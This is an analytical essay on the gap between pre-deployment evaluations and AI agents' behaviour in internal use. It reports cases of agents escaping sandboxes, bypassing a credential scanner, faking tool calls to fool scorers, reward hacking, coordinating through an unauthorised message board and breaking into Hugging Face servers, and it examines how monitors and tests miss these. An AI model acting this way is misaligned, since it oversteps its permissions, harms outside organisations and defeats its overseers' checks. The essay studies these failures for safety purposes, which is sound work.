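# The gap between pre-deployment evaluations and the behaviour of AI models in internal use

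## What pre-deployment evaluation and internal deployment are

A new AI model can pass its developer's tests and then, once the company's own staff start using it, do things the tests did not show. Why do the tests miss this behaviour, and what other evidence could warn the company in time?

In 2026, OpenAI paused staff use of a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* quotes the company as saying that as tasks get longer, "failures that evaluations miss may carry greater consequences".

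A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or conduct before a given group of people is allowed to use it. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's staff for practical work, usually before public release. It matters which group is meant, because a test run before public release can take place long after staff started using the model. Most of the models discussed here are agents, which act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository rather than only answering in text.

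### What a model can reach at each stage

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the life of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

The research stage includes training, testing and some research use. Part of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This process produces huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Research use is sometimes on a larger scale than the public product allows. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, gives OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

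All of this takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's version restricts the model's privileges, uses virtual machines to separate its work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A model in training is supposed to have access to little beyond its task files and the tools that come with the task. OpenAI introduced this setup when it rebuilt its research systems after a July 2026 incident in which models under test escaped their isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

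Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model for work outside the sandbox, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. 日本時事新聞 and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese account of the same post, both report that staff can then give the model access to the internet, the company's Slack (its workplace messaging system), the source code and the internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The company also monitors how the model behaves in real work and takes that into account when it decides on release.

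External deployment sharply increases the number and variety of users, tasks and settings, and some users will try to make the model do harm. But a customer's agent ordinarily works with that customer's files and accounts and cannot access OpenAI's own repositories.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from one stage to the next. Before staff may use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests how easy it is to monitor and how well it is aligned, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. More tests follow before public release, including automated attacks and, for the most capable models, trials by outside parties. OpenAI then publishes results in a document called a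 system card. As access widens, OpenAI relies less on the sandbox and more on the model's own alignment as a safeguard.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessment draws on test results, outside research, expert advice, experience with other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI aspires to assemble such material into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

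### Testing what a model can do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, does much of the outside testing. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* lists the abilities METR examines, including developing software, exploiting security holes, acquiring resources and accelerating AI research.

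METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, over a hundred in all and mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. To the results METR fits a curve on which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

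p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The values of a and b come from the fit and differ between agents. The chance is one half when log t = a/b, and that value of t is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

In May 2026, METR reported a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic. When METR added the model to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. METR says it does not mean the time an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

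The steps on the scale are also unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly harder for a model than tasks that take about 2. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

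METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks with looser goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

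The commentator Ramez Naam makes a sharper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the chart suggests. He may well be right about how much work a company can hand over, but little follows from this about how models behave, because an agent can do damage on a task it never completes.

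### Testing what a model tends to do

An ability test shows whether a model can find a weakness in a company's security, while a test of conduct shows whether it looks for one when that would make an ordinary task easier. Looking for one is a misaligned action if neither the user nor the developer intended or allowed it.

To test an ability, the tester sets a hard task and tries to get the model's best performance. Conduct is harder to test because it depends on the situation, which the tester has to think of first. A model may also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result. A clean result is also weaker evidence about conduct than about ability, because a model that cannot do something will not do it anywhere, while one that merely did not do it may still do so in situations outside the test.

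In practice, testers need both kinds of evidence at once. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before deployment in 2025, it had to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, because that would have made the ability scores worthless. It had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that strategic underperformance looked unlikely and that the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the test conditions also reassured METR, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own statements.

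Such a review examines a trajectory, the whole sequence of a model's reasoning, actions and tool results on one task. An agent writes a few lines of reasoning, runs a command, reads the result and continues, perhaps hundreds of times, and a forbidden step can occur anywhere in the sequence. The reasoning it writes before or between its actions is its chain of thought. People cannot read all of this as fast as agents produce it, so developers use a monitor, which is a system (usually another model) that reads trajectories and flags or stops suspect ones.

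METR has tried to measure how often monitors miss things. In an experiment from its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), agents worked on tasks from METR's collection while a second model had to flag any agent that was also pursuing a side task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor see the agent's reasoning, which can help only as far as the reasoning is candid. OpenAI points out that a model that writes its plan to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out, so it tests for this property during training and before deployment.

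### Why internal use is a risk of its own

Testing before release is a practice borrowed from consumer goods. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that the comparison holds if most of the harm from AI comes from malicious customers or mass use, but that a powerful model can endanger people outside the company before it is released.

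METR gave several reasons. Thieves can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Testing before release does little about theft, and halting work on the model does not remove the danger because the weights still exist. Employees can also misuse the model in secret. Agents may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR wrote that agents inside a company could sabotage AI research, copy their own weights off the company's machines or win over human supporters, and that this could happen as early as training.

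METR thought pre-release tests were probably necessary but insufficient. It asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, monitor their own use of AI, secure model weights, and disclose how they handle unreleased models. It wanted AI companies to take precautions long before deployment, as society already expects of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens.

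Company policy still focused largely on deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company would not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework also required safeguards during development, regardless of deployment plans, but only for models at the higher "Critical" level. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

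Also in April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, published a primer on internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined the term as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and described how this differs from a public release: the system may run with different safeguards and permissions, people inside the company or other AI systems have privileged access to it, and the company uses it for its most valuable work, above all AI research. A company that automates its researchers' work gains an advantage over its rivals, so it has a motive to keep its best model internal, possibly permanently.

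Their main fear was that a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, would help develop its successors or even replace safety researchers. They recommended tests for scheming before internal use, tiers of access for staff, a dedicated oversight board, and system cards that selected officials would see before internal deployment.

Both texts based their arguments on what could happen. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used such models with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but noted that there was no public evidence either way. Developers can make less restricted versions of their models, such as the "helpful-only" image generators METR mentions, which follow requests without the public product's refusal training and filters. OpenAI says it has tightened its practice and now gives the models its staff use the same classifiers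 as its public ones. These classifiers are programs that detect requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Models still have more access in internal deployment than in evaluations. An agent that works in the company's repositories needs credentials for them, and if it takes a forbidden shortcut there, it can affect the code for the company's products or even for the monitors that are supposed to catch such shortcuts.

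The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion closely fits METR's argument. According to 日本時事新聞, the model that did most of it was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check tied to public release would never have happened. The model broke out during a security evaluation. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that count, which is so far the state's allegation. An agent can cause the same damage without scheming if it breaks a rule to finish its assigned task.

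OpenAI now tests models before staff may use them outside the sandbox, much as METR had asked. These tests can still catch only behaviour that the test situations bring out, and a sandbox without live internet, colleagues on Slack or a working codebase lacks much of what the model will encounter once staff start using it.

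## Case reports: what models did that tests had not shown

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, discusses the model whose use OpenAI paused. The model has no public name. OpenAI trained it to work on one task by itself for very long periods. Such long-running models can act over hours, days or even weeks. Outsiders knew this one only from a result in mathematics. According to the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions, OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that the model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart.

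OpenAI gave the model to a limited group inside the company, monitored its behaviour, and saw it do things that the deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and later let a limited group use the model again. Most of what the public knows about the failures concerns two episodes.

### A pull request and some private solutions

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public machine-learning contest created by Keller Jordan. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run agents on the contest, entrants train a small language model of 124 million parameters as efficiently as they can. OpenAI had its long-running model work on a version where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. The model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of the adjustment made at each training step), and this improved the result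 significantly.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. But under the contest's instructions, entrants submit results as a pull request (a proposal to add code to a shared repository) on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so it looked for a weakness, found one after an hour and opened the pull request.

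OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record entries cite it, the last of which needed 2,890 steps. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Opus found the pull request, built on it and credited it. The contest benefited and nobody was harmed, but a model had published its developer's unreleased work against instructions, and a competitor's model had used it.

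The two conflicting sets of instructions may explain why the model chose GitHub over Slack, but they don't explain what it did in the hour that followed. It treated the block on outside access as an obstacle, although such a block is about as clear a sign as a sandbox can give that the developer does not want the model to post anything publicly.

OpenAI writes that when earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they would simply stop and return to the user. Its description of the NanoGPT task is slightly different. There, earlier models were less persistent, "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up on the pull request. This suggests that they had also taken the contest's instructions as their own, and perhaps that some of them had looked for a way out of the sandbox. If so, earlier models had already made the wrong choice, and the new model differed in that it kept going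 until it succeeded. A tester looking at the earlier models' results would have seen an unfinished step and had little reason to worry.

In the other episode, OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt, but the model then found a way past the scanner.

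The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner. So it was not scheming, and anyone who read the session would have immediately understood what it was doing. The scanner could not detect this because it checked one action at a time. OpenAI concludes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would never approve.

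### What OpenAI left out

The NanoGPT run was an internal evaluation, although the post presents these episodes as lessons from internal use. The second episode also involved an evaluation's servers, and OpenAI does not say whether an employee had set the task as part of ordinary work. The only examples in the post that clearly come from staff work are mild ones from a later replay of real sessions. In one, a model searched other machines on the company's network without good reason.

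Test and use therefore overlap, and it is more helpful here to distinguish tests of ability from tests of conduct. The speedrun was designed to measure how well a model can improve a training method, but it also revealed whether a model respects its sandbox. When OpenAI writes that its evaluations missed these failures, it presumably means the tests it relies on to decide whether staff may use a model, not everything it calls an evaluation.

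OpenAI does not name those tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether it tested the model for sandbox escapes and found none, or never tested for them. If it did test for them, the result was misleading, and the company would have to doubt its other clean results too. If it did not, it could add the missing test and have some confidence in the rest.

OpenAI also refers to "incidents like these" without giving the number of failures or sessions. It does not say when the pause began or how long it lasted. The pause probably ended in June or at the very start of July, since OpenAI had restored access "several weeks" before 20 July.

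### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident had already happened when the post appeared, and it also began with a test of ability. ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, the model has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from attempting such attacks. It put the agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service to install software packages.

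The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, so those tasks have no proper solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but on 8 July a stuck agent began leaving messages in the shared package service, where other agents found them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had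 left exposed, and about 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that between 11 and 13 July the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found a total of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

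Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's first statement, published on 21 July, described the agents as seeking the test's solutions. METR later found that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

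Many agents recognised that they were overstepping. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. Another agent's approval was sometimes enough to persuade an agent to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that held back because the user had not asked for an attack on outside systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to.

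About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Agents running on the internal model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. This suggests that the behaviour was not limited to one experimental model, although the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use has safeguards that were missing here.

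Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff found the agents only on 19 July, through an alert about a different set of actions. Agents had broken out of their sandbox into OpenAI's own research systems and gained full administrator rights over a cluster of machines. Yet another internal model had carried out some of these actions. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and linked the agents to the intrusion.

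### Warning signs in the records

OpenAI had evidence of this kind of behaviour before July. On 8 May an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get onto the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent that also lacked a file left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

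A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responding staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it knew of, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

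When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found similar cases on a smaller scale. One agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the site's interface did not allow. The agent took full control of the machine to change the time. Training rewarded this too, so both cases appeared in the scores as successes.

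The Hugging Face attack was a different kind of failure from the one OpenAI had described on 20 July, because the behaviour had appeared in training runs and tests weeks earlier. But a score records only whether an agent completed its task, and somebody has to read the trajectory to find out how. OpenAI had monitors reading the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these cybersecurity evaluations. The company believes its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

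The trajectories may not be fully reliable. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed contained faked tool calls, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. All the cases it found were small trials, and the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. But OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may have looked at different logs or different attempts. METR's finding is safer to rely on because it is more detailed and concerns the transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied.

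METR's figures also need some caution. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand transcripts to read, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and caught it making errors. The broad course of events does not depend on the model's reading, since OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree on it and Hugging Face saw the intrusion from its own side. Details such as how many agents did what, and why, are estimates.

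### Whether it was the same model

In the post of 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards since redeployment began". Redeployment had begun several weeks earlier, so the attack on Hugging Face fell within the period that statement covers. The post does not mention the attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents on the day it published the post.

The statement can still be accurate if it is read as applying only to the long-running model, in limited use by staff, under the new safeguards. OpenAI explained a day later that the attack came out of an evaluation for which it had deliberately left those safeguards off. But the statement does not cover agents in another part of the company, which were getting past the sandbox, their main safeguard.

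OpenAI has not disclosed whether the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is the one that led the attack. They are probably two models, perhaps with a common ancestor. OpenAI announced the Erdős result on 20 May, and it began the reinforcement learning runs for its new research models, including the attacking model, over the course of May and June. A model that had barely started this training is unlikely to have produced the proof. However, the two models are described in similar terms. OpenAI says that it trained the attacking model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and that a small number of its personnel used it for internal research. METR might have been able to settle the matter, but OpenAI removed some context about the main model's training and use from METR's report.

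Whether there was one model or two may not matter much to the question of what tests miss. If there were two, OpenAI had trained at least two models that would break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and its changes to one did not protect the company from the other.

### Other tests and training runs that reached outside systems

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that the company had misconfigured them. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. This is weaker evidence about how models behave than the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had to find unknown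 flaws to get out. The misconfiguration makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic's models bypassed a restriction or faced none.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cybersecurity tests. METR cites the report when noting that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards. If so, the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's way of training models. OpenAI has also had incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that these were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

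In another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work with its most capable models. The contact was trivial next to the events of July, but it is more troubling than its size suggests because it came less than a month after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation of its research systems from the internet.

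### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. In the NanoGPT episode, OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox to hand in some results, even though nobody had asked it to break out and the stakes were low.

These cases give little indication of how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI gives neither the number of failures nor the number of sessions for the long-running model, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. There are figures for the Hugging Face attack, but they are hard to use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200, or at most around 6 percent, ended up on the message board. Among agents that had spent some hours on the board, more than 90 percent joined the attack. The 6 percent figure depends on how many agents happened to come across the board, and the 90 percent figure on how far they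 followed one another, so neither is much help in predicting what an agent would do when working alone on a bug for one employee.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. California's lawsuit alleges far more incidents at OpenAI than the company has described in detail. A developer that looks hard for failures and reports them will appear worse than one that does neither, so comparing companies by their case reports is risky.

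OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These factors were not rare individually, though their exact combination may well be. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's review found that, during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly shared data they should not have. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

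The cases also do not prove that testing could never have caught these failures. OpenAI argues in its post on the long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. This is surely right in general, but the sandbox escape happened during an evaluation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym, so such a test was feasible, at least once the company knew what to look for.

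In the new test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A tester who had tried the same tasks only in the ChatGPT set-up could easily have missed this behaviour.

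## Why longer tasks expose failures that tests miss

OpenAI attributes the failures of its paused model to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The calculations below use basic probability to show how large this effect could be. Their failure rates are illustrative unless sourced, because OpenAI has not published real ones for that model.

### Rare failures and the number of trials

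Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in a fraction p of its trajectories, and that trajectories are independent of one another. The chance that n trajectories all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has a failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 trajectories. A test suite of 2,000 trajectories has only about an 18 percent chance of showing the failure, so most developers with such a model would not see it. If staff then run the same model 100,000 times, they can expect about ten failures, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 percent.

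An evaluation that finds no failures in n trajectories still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95 percent bound is the rate p at which all n trajectories would be clean only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 clean trajectories, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 667. At a rate just under that bound, 100,000 trajectories of internal use would contain about 150 failures.

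Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often test suites of different sizes would come out clean by luck. The figures are percentages:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 | 12.2 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | under 0.1 |
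| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

The largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, but a tester needs about 30,000 items to have less than a 5 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs 1 in 10,000 times.

It is even harder to tell whether a change to the model has helped. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures either before or after extra training on secure examples. If training halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 runs would rise only from 82 to 90 percent.

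Testers can sometimes forecast failures they have not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more queries, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Sampling long trajectories takes much more computation than sampling single queries, so the method may be harder to apply to agents that work for days.

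All of this assumes independent trials, but tests are rarely independent because testers write many of them from the same few templates. Kaur cites a standard correction under which 2,000 tests, in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 590 independent tests. Getting a clean result by luck is therefore more likely than the formula implies.

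Staff sessions also resemble one another, so it is somewhat too confident to call a failure in 100,000 sessions nearly certain. But failures with a common cause tend to happen together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### More steps in each task

The same formula applies within a single trajectory. If every step carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a misaligned action, a 50-step task has a 0.05 percent risk of at least one such action, and a 5,000-step task has a risk of about 4.9 percent. If a developer tests the model on the short tasks and its staff then use it for the long ones, the failure rate per task would be nearly a hundred times what the developer measured. A set of 2,000 short tests contains 100,000 steps, the same number as 20 long tasks.

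The risk per step is unlikely to stay constant. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general form. If λ_t is the risk that the first failure happens at step t, the chance of getting through N steps is

(1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_N)

Some evidence suggests that the risk falls as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested a constant risk as a starting assumption, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that contradicted it. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve on which the accumulated risk grows roughly as task length to the power of 0.6. On that curve, a task 100 times as long carries about 16 times the accumulated risk, and the 4.9 percent in the example would fall to about 0.8 percent.

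However, Hamilton's data concern only whether agents complete their tasks. An agent could become more likely to finish a job while losing track of the limits set at the start, and OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. The risk of a misaligned action at each step may therefore rise as a run goes on.

Errors also make further errors more likely. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analysed, the error rate was 3.1 percent after a correct step and 8.9 percent after a wrong one. If the average error rate stays the same, this dependence makes flawless runs more common than the simple formula predicts, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Those runs go badly wrong.

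An agent's success on a long task depends a lot on whether it notices its errors. In an example with invented numbers, Wang and colleagues give each step a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and each further step a 5 percent chance of turning an uncorrected error into irreversible failure. About 10 percent of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps if the agent never corrects itself, compared with about 60 percent if it has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step.

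In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence of the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures cannot show how often agents recover in general, since Wang and colleagues looked only at failures and had an AI model annotate them. But they suggest that a short test can include the original error and still end before any harm appears.

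### Repeated attempts

Persistence matters most when an agent runs into an obstacle. If each attempt to get around a security restriction has a 1 percent chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through. OpenAI's paused model needed an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, so a test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded that the sandbox held.

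If the attempts are not independent, the chance of success can be lower or higher than 63 percent. If one sandbox in a hundred has an obvious flaw and the others have none, 100 attempts in the same sandbox are no more likely to succeed than one. If the agent learns from each failed attempt, or other agents tell it what they have found, its chance is higher than 63 percent.

Many break-outs require an agent to complete several stages in order, such as finding a password, reaching a server and then gaining control of it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose there are four stages and the agent has 100 attempts in all, each with a 1 percent chance of passing the current stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing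 all four stages is about 1 in a million. If it keeps the stages it has already passed, it needs only four successes among the 100 attempts, and the chance is about 1.8 percent.

They applied this reasoning to published results from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models at each of four stages of a task. Both models failed all ten attempts at every stage. If each failure erases all progress, these results give 97.5 percent confidence that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. A long-running agent with its own files, notes and saved credentials is closer to the second case, although a developer can erase some of that progress by wiping the workspace or revoking the credentials.

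The calculation also requires that the agent never has a better chance in real use than it had from the tester's prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests cannot check this.

### Conditions that the tests lack

A model's overall failure rate is an average over the situations in which people use it. If situation i makes up a share w_i of the work and the model fails in a fraction r_i of such cases, the overall rate is

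w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + w_3·r_3 + …

Situations can occur at different rates in a test suite than in internal use. An agent might misbehave in half of the sessions where a service it depends on goes down midway, and never otherwise. If this happens in 2 percent of staff sessions, the agent misbehaves in 1 percent of all sessions. A million tests in which services never go down would show no misbehaviour. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 3 in a million, which is correct for the suite, but the rate in staff sessions would be more than 3,000 times higher. Kaur makes the general point that a test result with no failures places no limit on failures in real use without some assumption that links the two.

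A failing service is a relevant example because unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, according to OpenAI's work reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Such failures are normal in daily work, but testers who want repeatable results have good reason to exclude them.

The mix of tasks differs too. Kaur compared two public suites of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary chat, so it is weak evidence about attacks or about agents working inside a company. For those agents, the difference in permissions probably matters more, because testers who run an agent without access to Slack will never see it post the wrong thing there, however many times they run it.

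Instructions also differ between tests and internal use. A test designer usually writes one set and makes sure it is consistent. In a company, an agent may get conflicting instructions from the user, a file in the repository and a colleague's message. The conflict between Slack and GitHub in OpenAI's speedrun task is an example.

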